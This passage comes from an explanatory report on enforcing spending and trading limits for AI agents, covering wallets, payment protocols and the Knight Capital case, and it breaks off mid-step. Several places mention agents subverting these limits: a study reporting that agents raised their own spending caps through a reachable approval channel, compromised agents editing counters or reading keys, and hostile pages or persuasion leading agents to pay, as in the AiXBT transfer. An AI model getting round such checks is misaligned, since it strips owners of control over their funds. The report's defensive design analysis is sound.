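The locked counter is ordinary code that lets only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve from it. Each reservation was $0.00031, so a second didn't fit in the budget until the first call had settled. After that, $0.00037 was available, and a sub-agent that retried could have made its call.

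Splitting the budget removes the need for a lock, because each sub-agent has its own share, but it can leave money that no sub-agent can use. With the smaller cap, each share was $0.0002, too little for even one reservation, so this version stayed within its budget only because it did no work.

Khan's own contribution is the split version, written so that the programming language Rust rejects any program that copies a budget or spends it twice. This protects against a programmer forgetting the lock. It doesn't enforce the cap any better than a correct counter, and with a single agent, a four-line Python counter performed just as well.

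Khan set the model to give nearly the same answer every time, so the thirty runs were close to repeats, and thirty failures out of thirty should not be read as a failure rate. With a cap of $0.0007, the careless version would have passed every time. The same code can therefore work for months and then fail when somebody adds a fourth sub-agent.

### The cost of reserving ahead

To reserve money for a model call, the software has to estimate the call's highest possible cost. It can estimate the size of the input from the length of the text and assume that the reply will be as long as the settings allow. Both figures are usually too high. Khan's default method reserved 4 to 6 times the actual cost.

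Suppose each call costs 10 cents but the software reserves 50 cents for it. A $500 limit then covers 1,000 calls in progress at once instead of 5,000. The agent gets the excess back as each call settles, so over-reserving mainly matters near the end of the budget, when the remaining money could pay for several calls but can't cover one reservation. In a live test with a $0.05 cap, Khan's software completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest after spending $0.0404, leaving about a fifth of the budget unused.

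More accurate cost estimates take longer. A method that learned from past calls lowered the typical reservation to about twice the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the input tokens brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds to every call. That delay is acceptable for an agent that makes a few expensive calls, but probably not for one that makes thousands of cheap calls.

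The estimate fails for models that reason before they answer. Providers charge for reasoning tokens even when the customer never sees them, and Khan reports that a model can produce 5 to 50 times as many of them as visible reply tokens. He also says the usual maximum-output setting doesn't limit reasoning tokens, so a reservation based on it can be far too small. The owner should check what the provider's setting covers and set a separate reasoning limit if the provider offers one. A limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents to each reservation.

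The software must also rely on the provider's report of what each call used. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half the true cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their cap. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded its cap, by 138% on average. Comparing the software's total with the real bill after every three calls cut the average overrun to 23%, but few providers publish their billing data that quickly.

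### Hard caps, alerts and counters

A provider can enforce a hard cap even if the owner's software has a bug, because every request has to pass through the provider's servers. The terms differ a good deal:

| Control | Period | What it covers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hard limit | Month | An organisation or a project | The owner has to turn enforcement on |
| Anthropic's *Rate limits* | Month | An organisation or a workspace | A cap on the default workspace may miss some usage |
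| Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* | Month | One eligible service in one project | Other services keep charging |
| Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* | Month | A workspace | There is no cap unless the owner sets one |

A spending cap on Anthropic's default workspace may not count some usage, including sessions of Claude Managed Agents, the company's service for hosting agents. A limit on the whole organisation does cover those sessions. Anthropic also sets its own monthly maximum, which ranges from $500 to $200,000 on its standard tiers, so an organisation on the highest tier that sets no limit of its own has very little protection.

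Spending can slightly exceed OpenAI's hard limit, much as it can with the Gemini caps described earlier. Google Cloud suggests setting a cap a little below the most the customer can afford. When a Google Cloud cap stops a service, somebody has to lift the block manually, according to IT Brief UK. This is safer than an automatic restart at the start of the month, but it could leave a legitimate agent idle for longer.

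A control can also change without the owner noticing. In May 2024, Willison (2024), a software developer, welcomed a new monthly cap for OpenAI projects. According to the settings page, requests above the limit would be rejected. A customer later wrote in the forum post *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that the limits now only triggered notifications and that the documentation was wrong. OpenAI's current documentation again describes an optional hard limit. An owner who set up a project under the old rules should check that enforcement is on.

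All the provider caps in the table are monthly, so an agent can spend the whole month's allowance in an afternoon. A daily limit needs a counter on the owner's side, which can also cover several providers at once. Khan's tests suggest that many existing counters would not reliably enforce such a limit. He gave five common tools the same looping task and a cap of $0.02, and all five exceeded it in every run. Some limited the number of steps rather than the cost, while others added up the cost only after each call. A counter that reserved money before each call stayed within the cap.

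An owner can use all three controls together. Suppose an agent normally spends $20 a day on model calls. A counter that allows $50 in any 24 hours would limit the loss over the 60-hour weekend to $150. If the counter failed, a hard cap of $1,000 a month at the provider would still stop the agent, after a slight overrun. An alert at $40 a day wouldn't block any spending, but it could prompt somebody to step in on Friday night instead of Monday morning.

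## Enforcing limits in accounts, wallets and payment networks

How easily an agent can get past a spending limit depends mostly on where the owner puts it.

### A separate account or a shared login

The simplest way to cap an agent's spending is to open a second account, put $500 in it and give the agent access only to that account. The bank enforces the cap by declining any payment the balance can't cover. The owner has to turn off overdrafts and automatic top-ups, but doesn't need to write any rules or trust the agent's software.

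An agent logged in to the main account can usually do whatever the owner can do online, such as send transfers, add payees and change the contact details. The bank applies the owner's limits because the login looks like the owner's. If the account holds $50,000 and allows $10,000 of transfers per calendar day, an agent that goes wrong from Friday evening to Monday morning can send $40,000, compared with $500 from the separate account.

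Many issuers let a business create a virtual card with a spending limit and a list of permitted merchant types. These restrictions are useful but leave some gaps. A merchant's category describes the seller, not the goods, so an agent with a card restricted to supermarkets can still buy gift cards. A hotel or restaurant can also collect somewhat more than the issuer first approved.

As a shortcut, many teams give the agent an ordinary company card or store a reusable key in its code. Philips (2026), an engineer at Lead Bank in the US, warns that people copy such credentials into scripts and reuse them elsewhere, where the original restrictions may not apply. Fraud systems can also block purchases the owner wanted on a shared card, because they treat rapid, automated payments as suspicious.

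### Banks that restrict agents

In autumn 2026 Citigroup and Bank of America became the latest large banks to restrict AI agents' access to customer accounts, according to The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, which cites the Financial Times. The restrictions concerned tools such as Muse, Meta's personal assistant, which can manage a customer's spending. TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* reports that the bank also asked customers not to give AI tools their usernames and passwords. Some customers had been locked out after the bank flagged an agent's payment as unauthorised, and others had disputed purchases they never wanted.

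*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) explains that banks can't tell an authorised agent from a rogue one, so some block agents completely and others let them only read account data. Read-only access prevents an agent from sending money, but the agent could still leak the customer's financial records.

Banks may have a commercial motive too. Danny Lohrfink, cofounder of Wealth.com, told The Daily Upside that banks profit from cash that customers leave in low-interest accounts. An agent that kept moving $1,000 to whichever account paid the most interest would reduce that profit, though Lohrfink also thinks agents shouldn't move money unsupervised. A bank concerned only about security could offer customers a capped account for their agents, so whether banks do this may show how much the deposits matter to them.

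In April, before these restrictions, Philips argued for something similar. He wants a wallet that keeps the signing key away from the agent and checks each payment against limits on payee, amount, rate, time and category. It would issue short-lived approvals and record why it approved or refused each request. His employer provides banking services to technology companies and could benefit from such products, although he says the opinions are his own. His proposal is compatible with Bank of America's request, because an agent with its own limited spending rights doesn't need the customer's password.

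### Four places to put a limit

Suppose an agent has a $500 limit and an attacker wants it to send $5,000. What has to go wrong depends on where the limit is:

| Where the limit is | Example | What must fail before $5,000 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the model | "Never spend more than $500" in the prompt | The model misreads or disregards the instruction once |
| The agent's own program | A counter in the code that makes payments | The counter has a bug, or the agent changes it or uses the key directly |
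| A separate signer or policy engine | A wallet service that checks payments before signing | The service has a fault, somebody steals its key or changes its rules |
| The account itself | A prepaid bank account, or a smart account with built-in rules | The bank's systems or the account's code fail, or somebody gets the owner's credentials |

In every row, the limit also fails if the agent has another way to pay.

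An instruction is the weakest of these because an attacker can keep trying to get around it. If a model resists 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, is based on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent hostile instructions from reaching a model. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. An owner should still include the budget in the agent's instructions, because this makes an agent with $500 less likely to plan a $700 trip and run out of money halfway.

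A check in the agent's own program catches honest mistakes, such as one like Lobstar Wilde's. It offers much less protection if the agent can run commands on the same computer, because the agent may be able to edit the running total or read the key from a file. Wang states that his protocol's guarantee does not hold if a compromised agent can call the signing functions directly.

To prevent this, Wang puts the rules, the running totals and the signing functions in a separate process, with storage that the agent can't write to. The process reads the recipient and amount from the transaction it is about to sign rather than from the agent's description. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a $5 payment and submit a $5,000 one for signature. The process refers any transaction it can't interpret to the owner.

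Each request then goes through eight checks: the amount, the time of day, the recipient's address, the blockchain, the type of action, whether the payee is new, the balance that would remain, and the budget for the period. Wang's claim that these checks block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

If a separate signer enforces the spending limit but the account accepts any payment with a valid signature, a thief who steals the key from the signer can ignore the limit. Enforcing the limit in the account's own code removes this weakness, because a thief with the agent's key still can't exceed it.

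Rules in a blockchain account are slower to change, though. To withdraw the agent's access, the owner has to send a transaction and wait for the network to process it, while a server can refuse the agent's next request immediately. According to Alchemy's *Agent wallets* (2026), Turnkey, Cobo and one of Alchemy's own products enforce their rules before signing, while Crossmint and another Alchemy product enforce them in the account.

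Alchemy recommends a server check for fast shutdown, with account rules as a backup. It sells both kinds of product, but the advice seems right for an account with a large balance. The two layers should have different administrators, or at least different logins, so that someone who steals one password can't remove both.

### A payment with a session key

A smart account is a blockchain account whose own code determines which transactions are valid. The owner can therefore give an agent a session key, a secondary signing key that works only within stated limits.

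Suppose a smart account holds 5,000 USDC and the agent needs to buy data from one seller. The owner allows it to transfer up to 100 USDC in total to that seller before 6 p.m. tomorrow. The agent has already spent $60 when it finds a dataset for $30:

1. Before any of these purchases, the agent's software created a session key and the owner signed a grant that named the key and its limits. The owner's main key stayed with the owner.
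2. To buy the dataset, the agent prepares a request to transfer $30 and signs it with the session key.
3. A relay service, known as a bundler, submits the request to the blockchain.
4. The account's code checks that the signature matches the session key in the grant and that the grant hasn't expired.
5. It checks that the request calls the USDC contract's transfer function and that the recipient is the approved seller.
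6. It adds $30 to the running total of $60 and confirms that the result is no more than $100.
7. It makes the transfer and stores $90 as the new total.

If the agent then tries to spend $20, the account rejects the request because the total would reach $110, even though the account still holds $4,910. The order of the checks varies between accounts, and some checks run after the account has started to carry out the request. If one of those checks fails, the transfer is reversed, but there may still be a network fee.

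Three Ethereum standards cover different parts of this process:

- ERC-4337 defines how a request gets from the bundler to the account. A shared contract, the EntryPoint, asks the account to validate the request and then has it carry out the action. Each account's developers choose the validation rules.
- ERC-7710 defines how one account can use authority that another has delegated to it. The agent's account presents the delegation to a manager contract, which checks it and then has the owner's account act.
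- ERC-7715 defines how an application asks a wallet for a permission, such as the right to spend a certain amount before a certain date. The wallet can then show the request to the owner in a standard form.

A product can follow all three and still have no useful limit, because the owner may grant a broad permission or the account's code may not check permissions properly. The owner needs to see the actual permissions. Alchemy's permissions can cap the amount of a token, cap network fees, restrict the agent to certain contracts or functions, and set an expiry. They also include a "root" permission that gives the session key full control of the account.

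Alchemy's token cap counts approvals as well as transfers. Otherwise, an agent that couldn't send $5,000 might approve a thief's contract to take it. But Alchemy lists no restriction on the payee of an ordinary token transfer. Allowing calls only to the USDC contract doesn't restrict the payee either, because every USDC transfer calls that contract. An owner who wants step 5 to include the recipient needs an account whose code reads the payee's address inside the request.

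The EIP-7702 standard also lets the owner of an ordinary Ethereum account add smart-account code to it. The account's original key still has full control. If the agent has ever had access to that key, adding a session key with a $100 limit doesn't make the account safe, and the owner should move the money to a new account.

### A payment through a policy engine

A policy engine is a component outside the agent that checks each payment against rules before signing it. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes one in its wallet for agents. In the mode called server-wallet, MetaMask keeps the key in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server's processor. A payment then goes through these steps:

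1. The agent submits the request through a command-line program.
2. The wallet service may simulate the transaction to see what it would do, scan it for known threats and compare it with the owner's policies.
3. If a policy requires approval, or the scan flags the transaction, the service holds the request until the owner approves it in MetaMask's mobile app or by email.
4. The service signs the transaction, and the agent can use a tracking number to find out what happened.

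A large unauthorised payment could get through only if the agent found a gap in the policies or the owner approved something they shouldn't. Simulation helps in both cases because it can show that a transaction described as a small purchase would empty the wallet.

The same product offers much weaker protection in its "bring your own wallet" mode, where the owner supplies a recovery phrase, the list of words from which software can recreate the private key. MetaMask's program reads the phrase from a setting on the owner's computer. An agent that can run commands there may be able to read it too, and could then sign payments with any other wallet software. MetaMask's two trading modes, Guard and Beast, which determine how it enforces policies, apply only to server wallets.

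Circle's agent wallets split the key into two shares, and signing requires both. Circle says that it can't move money without the user and that the agent never gets either share. The service also checks every transfer against sanctions lists.

The owner can set caps and also limit the wallet to approved recipients and contracts. The caps in Circle's instructions apply to USDC transfers, but the wallet can also hold ether, EURC (Circle's euro stablecoin) and other tokens. If it holds $1,000 of USDC and $3,000 of ether, a $500 daily USDC cap may not protect the ether. It would be safer to keep only USDC in the wallet and allow only the contracts the agent needs. Circle's policies don't work on test networks, so the owner has to test them with small amounts of real money.

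An agent that uses a separate signer may still have no limit on its total spending. Alchemy's command-line product keeps the private key away from the agent, and the owner chooses which actions to allow and when access expires. But permission to send money is either on or off, with no cap on the total, so an agent allowed to send from a wallet holding $1,000 can lose all of it. For x402 purchases, each command must state a maximum payment, but the agent writes the command and so presumably chooses the maximum.

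### A purchase under an AP2 mandate

In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a mandate is a signed record of what the owner has authorised an agent to buy, and within what limits. Sellers and payment companies can use it to enforce those limits, so the agent doesn't need a special wallet. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

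Version 0.2 uses two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and the seller checks it. A payment mandate covers the money, and the company that supplies the card or other payment credential checks it. If the owner won't be present for the purchase, each type starts with an "open" mandate that lists the owner's conditions, and the agent later adds a "closed" one for a particular purchase.

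AP2's documentation includes an example in which an agent buys limited-edition shoes for $199:

1. The agent drafts open mandates for one pair of shoes from one shop, at a price of no more than $200, within the next hour.
2. The owner reviews the conditions on a screen that no language model controls, and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them.
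3. The agent finds the shoes. The shop signs a checkout record that lists the item and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. A code calculated from the shop's record ties them to this purchase.
5. The credential provider checks the payee and the amount against the owner's conditions, and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the item, the quantity and its own identity against the checkout mandate. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout, and then takes the payment.

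AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary, predictable code to do all this checking, even at a company that uses AI agents. A hostile web page might lead the agent to buy a worse pair of shoes if the owner's conditions allow a choice, but it could not make the agent pay $2,000 for them or send the money to another shop unless the credential provider skipped its checks or made a mistake.

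However, the $200 condition applies to each purchase, so a compromised agent might use the same open mandate to buy the shoes twice, with each $199 payment satisfying the conditions. AP2 prohibits the agent from presenting the mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. But AP2 also assumes that the agent may be compromised, so this rule relies on the component most likely to break it. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject the duplicate, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

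For repeated purchases, the owner can add a total budget. The verifier must add up the earlier payments under the mandate and refuse any new payment that would take the total over the budget. This works well if one company sees every payment. If the mandate allows two cards from different providers, each provider might count only the payments on its own card, and the agent could spend $2,000 on a $1,000 budget. The owner can avoid this problem by allowing only one card and keeping only $1,000 on it.

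The documentation could also lead developers to set the wrong amount. It defines the limit for one payment in cents, so $200 is 20000, although one of its examples uses 100.50. Its example budget is 1000.00, which looks like dollars. A developer who enters 20000 as a budget, meaning $200, might authorise $20,000. It would be sensible to test the software with a purchase slightly above the intended limit.

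The agent's provider can also sign mandates on the owner's behalf, if the companies checking them trust that provider. This is convenient, but somebody who stole the provider's signing key might be able to create mandates the owner never approved. An owner with a lot of money at stake should prefer mandates that require their own signature.

### A session with money in escrow

An agent that makes thousands of tiny purchases from one seller can use an escrow session under the Machine Payments Protocol, which Mao and colleagues considered the most mature of the agent payment systems they examined in early 2026. In a typical design of this kind, a session works as follows:

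1. The agent deposits $20 in an escrow contract and names the seller.
2. For each two-cent query, it signs a voucher that states the total owed so far: $0.02, then $0.04, then $0.06. The vouchers go directly to the seller without a blockchain transaction.
3. After 370 queries, the seller submits the latest voucher, for $7.40.
4. The contract pays the seller $7.40 and returns $12.60 to the agent's wallet.

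The deposit caps what the contract can pay the seller. If the contract holds $20 and the agent signs a voucher for $5,000, the seller can get at most $20, unless the contract has a serious bug or the agent deposits more money.

An agent that can open sessions freely can lose more than one deposit. If its wallet holds $1,000, a compromised agent could deposit $20 in each of 50 sessions with an attacker posing as 50 sellers. The wallet therefore needs its own limit on total deposits. With a rolling 24-hour limit of $60, the agent could open at most three such sessions in that period.

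Escrow also doesn't ensure that the agent gets anything for its money. A confused agent could sign a voucher for the full $20 before making any queries. Smaller deposits reduce this risk but require more blockchain transactions. If opening and closing a session costs 10 cents in total, the fees are 0.5% of a $20 deposit and 10% of a $1 deposit. A deposit that covers about a day's use seems a reasonable compromise.

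### ERC-8004 does not limit spending

Mao and colleagues write in their survey that ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agents, introduces spending limits and ways to revoke access, and helps contracts distinguish an agent's transactions from a person's. An owner who read this might think that registering an agent under ERC-8004 limits its spending.

The standard itself doesn't support that description. The August 2025 draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) defines three registries. One records agents' identities, another handles feedback from their clients, and the third records independent checks of their work. The draft says payment systems are "not covered here". A later version on Ethereum's standards site keeps the three registries and says the same about payments. Its functions let people register agents, score them from 0 to 100 and request checks of their work, but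 none of them sets or checks a spending limit.

Other descriptions agree with the standard. Singh (2026) describes the same three registries, and Philips calls ERC-8004 an identity layer that still needs a wallet to control the money. Mao and colleagues appear to be wrong on this point, but their account of escrow sessions doesn't depend on it.

ERC-8004 might still help an owner decide whom an agent may pay. A policy engine could block payments to any seller without enough good feedback. But according to the standard, fake clients can inflate an agent's reputation, and registering an agent doesn't show that its advertised services are real or harmless. An owner who uses these scores to approve payees should also set a spending limit.

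### Who can change the limits

A limit is only as secure as the process for changing it. In March 2025 AiXBT, an agent that posted about crypto markets on X, sent a stranger about 55 ether, then worth just over $100,000. The agent's maintainer said an attacker had got into its control dashboard and queued the replies that triggered the transfer, but some people on X thought the attacker had talked the agent into paying.

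A $500 limit in the wallet would have blocked the transfer in either case, provided the dashboard couldn't change it. If it could, an attacker who controlled the dashboard could have raised the limit first. The login used to run an agent day to day should therefore not be able to increase the agent's spending limit.

The people and programs that monitor the agent should be able to lower a limit at once, because a false alarm might waste a few hours of work, while waiting for permission could lose the whole balance. Wang's protocol requires the owner's signature even to freeze an agent. This stops an attacker from shutting the agent down, but it may leave the agent running while the owner is asleep. Unless an interruption would be very expensive, it seems better to let a monitoring program freeze the agent and let only the owner restart it.

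Raising a limit should require another person and a delay. The earlier example wallet held $1,000, could refill from a $50,000 account and had a $500 daily limit. Suppose an attacker gets into its dashboard at 9 p.m. on Friday and asks for a daily limit of $60,000. The owner receives a notice but doesn't look at it until 9 a.m. on Monday:

| Delay before a higher limit applies | Most that can be lost by Monday |
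|---|---|
| None | $51,000 |
| 24 hours | $51,000 |
| 72 hours | $1,750 |

A 24-hour delay doesn't help if an attacker changes the limit on Friday night, because the new limit takes effect on Saturday night, when nobody is watching. The delay has to be longer than the longest time the owner is likely to be away, and notice of the change has to go somewhere the attacker can't delete it.

Many changes have the same effect as raising a limit, so they need the same protection:

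- adding an approved payee or removing a blocked one
- extending an expiry date or creating another key
- turning on automatic top-ups
- raising the approval threshold
- deleting and recreating a limit, if this resets the running total to zero

How the software combines policies determines which other changes are dangerous. Wang's protocol approves a payment if any one policy allows it. Suppose an owner allows $500 a day to approved suppliers, and a developer adds a temporary policy that allows $5,000 to anybody. The agent can then send $5,000 to a stranger despite the first policy. Each new policy in such a system might expose more money, so adding one should require the full delay.

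If a payment has to satisfy every policy, the $500 limit still applies after the developer's addition. The dangerous change is deleting a policy. This design seems better for spending limits, because people add rules in a hurry more often than they remove them. A badly written rule can block every payment, but the owner will notice that quickly.

The approval also has to come through a channel the agent can't use. Circle confirms policy changes with a code that it emails to the address used for the agent's session. If the owner also lets the agent read that mailbox, the agent can approve its own request. Breckenridge and colleagues found that agents could raise their own spending caps when they could reach the approval channel. The code should go to a mailbox the agent has never had access to, or the owner should use an approval app on a phone the agent doesn't control. Wang's protocol requires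 a biometric check for an increase, which is harder for an agent to complete than copying a code from an email.

A 72-hour delay will sometimes interfere with legitimate work. If the agent finds a $700 flight on a Saturday and its limit is $500, the fare may be gone by Tuesday. The owner can approve that one payment from the main account and leave the limit at $500.

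## Limits for agents that trade or invest

A spending limit applies only to money that leaves an account, but a trading agent can lose money without sending any out. Suppose an agent has $10,000 and no right to withdraw. If it spends it all on a token and the token's price falls by 60%, the account is worth $4,000, even though nothing has left it.

An agent that trades with borrowed money can lose more than the owner deposited. If it adds $40,000 borrowed from a broker to the $10,000 deposit and buys $50,000 of shares, a 20% fall wipes out the deposit. After a 30% fall the shares are worth $35,000, so the owner has lost $15,000 and still owes the broker $5,000 after they are sold. Short selling, which means selling borrowed shares, has no maximum loss because the agent must eventually buy the shares back and their price can keep rising. In the earlier exposure formula, any loss beyond the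 deposit belongs in U, the obligations that are not limited by any balance.

An agent can also lose money to fees, even when prices don't change. If each trade costs 0.1% in fees and the agent trades its whole balance 200 times in a day, it loses about 18% of its balance.

### Five limits and how they fail

Trading firms use several limits together because each one misses losses that another catches. "Equity" in the table means what the owner would have left after selling everything and repaying any loans.

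| Limit | What it caps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | The value of one order | The agent sends many small orders |
| Gross position | The total value of everything the agent has bought or sold short | The price of a permitted holding falls |
| Leverage | Gross position divided by equity | The ratio rises when prices fall, without a new order |
| Price deviation | The gap between a trade's price and a reference price | The reference is wrong, or the market moves after the trade |
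| Cumulative loss | The total loss since a starting point, such as midnight | The price jumps past the trigger |

A limit on order size is the easiest to enforce because the software needs no record of earlier trades. It catches a misplaced decimal point but, like a cap on each payment, does not limit the total.

A gross position limit caps the total of purchases and short sales, while a net limit caps the difference between them. An agent that owns $10,000 of one company's shares and is short $9,000 of another's has a net position of only $1,000. If the first price falls and the second rises, the agent loses on both, so the gross figure of $19,000 is a better measure of the risk. Open orders have to count towards the limit too, so the software should reserve room for each order before sending it, as it does for payments.

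A limit on holdings valued at current prices lets the agent buy more as those prices fall. Under a $10,000 limit, if a $10,000 holding halves in value, the agent can buy another $5,000 and lose half of that too. A limit based on purchase prices would stop it from buying more while it still holds the first lot.

An agent's leverage can rise above its limit even if the agent doesn't trade. An agent with $50,000 of shares and $10,000 of equity has leverage of 5. If the shares fall 10%, it has $45,000 of shares and $5,000 of equity, so its leverage is 9. Software that checks leverage only when the agent places an order won't detect the increase. The broker may notice, and may sell the shares at a poor price to protect its loan.

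Whichever limits the owner sets, the software should usually still allow trades that reduce a position. Otherwise, an agent that has gone over its limit can't sell enough to get back under it.

### Loss stops and price jumps

A loss stop sells a holding, or halts trading, when losses reach a set amount. It limits the loss only if somebody is willing to buy near the trigger price.

Suppose an agent buys 100 shares at $100 and sets a stop at $90, intending to lose no more than $1,000. The shares close at $99, but bad news arrives overnight and trading opens at $70. The stop triggers, but the best available price is $70, so the agent loses $3,000. A stop with a minimum price of $88 would avoid selling at $70, but the agent would still hold shares that may fall further.

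Borrowing makes the error larger. With $40,000 of borrowed money, the agent could buy 500 shares and set the stop at $98, which also appears to limit the loss to $1,000. If the shares sold at $70 instead, the agent would lose $15,000, more than its deposit.

Keeping the position small enough that the owner can bear a sudden price drop is safer than relying on a stop-loss order. An owner who can bear to lose $1,000, and who thinks the shares could fall 40% before anybody can sell, should let the agent hold no more than $2,500 of them. The 40% is a guess, but relying on a stop-loss order also involves a guess, because the order works as planned only if prices don't jump.

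Loss stops have other drawbacks. A brief dip to $89 would make the agent sell just before a recovery, and in a thinly traded market somebody could cause the dip deliberately. A daily loss limit, like a daily spending limit, needs either a monthly limit as well or a rule that only a person can restart the agent.

### A $5 million daily trading limit

Suppose an agent may trade $5 million a day, and the software rejects any trade more than 0.5% worse than a reference price. The most it can lose in a day from bad execution, meaning trades at worse prices than the market offers, is:

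$5,000,000 × 0.005 = $25,000

The agent could lose this much without having $5 million. If it started with $100,000 and made 58 trades, alternately buying and selling with its whole balance and losing 0.5% each time, it would lose a quarter of the account. This assumes the meter counts both purchases and sales. If it counts only purchases, the agent can trade almost $10 million and lose nearly $50,000. A token bucket that starts full would also allow $10 million of trades in the first 24 hours.

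The reference price matters just as much. If the software uses the latest trade price, the agent's own purchases can push it up. Twenty purchases, each 0.5% above the one before, would raise the price by about 10%, and every one would pass the check. An average over the past half hour would be harder to move, but using it would block more legitimate trades when prices change quickly, including sales the owner wants.

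Even a perfect reference price doesn't limit losses from market moves. If the agent buys $5 million of an asset at the right price and it falls 10% overnight, the loss is $500,000, or 20 times the $25,000 bound on bad execution. A separate $1 million cap on the gross position would reduce the loss from that fall to $100,000. The owner could then lose up to $125,000 from one day's bad execution and one 10% fall. A cumulative loss limit would help because an agent that repeatedly bought after rises and sold after falls could lose more.

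### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost control of an automated trading program for about 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated. According to its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the fault was in SMARS, a program that split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

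SMARS still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. It was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician didn't install the new code on one of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders carrying the flag reached that server, they started Power Peg. It no longer had the counter that would have stopped it once an order was filled, so it kept buying and selling shares for customer orders that had already been filled.

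SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would probably have let nearly all of them through. Knight ended up long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. Its gross position was therefore about $6.65 billion, although its net position was only about $350 million.

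Knight had a position limit that might have stopped this. The unwanted shares went into an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a gross limit of $2 million. But Knight had not connected the limit to SMARS, the software that sent orders, so SMARS kept trading after the account exceeded the limit.

At its average rate of growth over the 45 minutes, Knight's position would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The final loss was about 7% of the gross position, so a connected limit of $2 million might have kept the loss to about $140,000. This is a rough estimate, because orders already on their way would have added to the position. The 33 Account also held positions from several other sources, so a hard limit might sometimes have interrupted ordinary trading, but the $460 million Knight lost would have covered the cost of many such interruptions.

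Its price limit didn't help either. SMARS rejected prices more than 9.5% worse than the best price available when it received the customer's order. The limit didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, as the 212 orders were. Even if it had applied, it would have allowed any number of trades at prices that had moved by less than 9.5%. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

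Knight's staff had several chances to step in. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Senior staff saw a large position building in the 33 Account at the open, but the monitoring screen showed only completed trades, didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

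Technicians then tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers start Power Peg as well. Knight had no written instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. It would have lost much less money if it had disconnected SMARS before looking for the cause.

The SEC also criticised Knight for reacting too narrowly to an earlier loss. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. An owner whose agent has just made a strange trade could easily make the same mistake by only adding a rule against that trade.

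### What rule 15c3-5 requires before an order leaves

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of loss. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including when they let customers trade through it.

A broker must have controls that are "reasonably designed" to stop three kinds of order before they reach the market:

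- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set limit on credit or capital
- orders with an unreasonable price or size, whether singly or added up over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

The credit and capital limits apply to the total, so a broker can't comply by checking each order or each trading desk separately. It also needs controls to ensure it meets its other regulatory requirements. It must keep a written description of all its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

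SEC investigators found that Knight had failed on nearly all of these points. Before the rule took effect in July 2011, Knight's staff concluded that the firm complied. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, but hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

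The rule gives an agent's owner only limited protection. Its stated purpose is to stop brokers from endangering themselves, other firms and the markets. A broker can satisfy it and still let an agent lose everything in a customer's account, because a customer who loses their own money doesn't necessarily endanger anyone else. The broker also chooses the thresholds, and may reasonably set them far above what the customer can afford to lose.

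Owners can copy the design, though. The check should be the last step before an order leaves, so that even an order caused by a fault in the agent has to pass through it. It should also compare the agent's orders with what somebody asked for. If the owner wants 100 shares, the software can count the shares already bought and block any order that would take the total above 100. Power Peg had lost this counter, and another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass the information to SMARS.

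### The Spark liquidity controller

Spark, a project that lends and invests stablecoins on several blockchains, has put similar checks into the code that holds its money. Ordinary automation software, rather than a language model, decides when to move funds, but the problem is the same. Spark assumes an attacker may take complete control of this software and tries to limit what the attacker could do.

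The operator, which Spark calls the relayer, is the off-chain software that requests transfers. A controller contract defines the actions the operator can request, and a proxy contract holds the funds. An administrator, acting for the project's governance, sets the limits and assigns the other three roles.

Suppose the operator wants to deposit $2 million of USDC in Aave, a blockchain lending service. Going by Spark's developer documentation, the request works like this:

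1. The operator calls the controller's function for depositing in Aave. It can't send an arbitrary transaction from the proxy.
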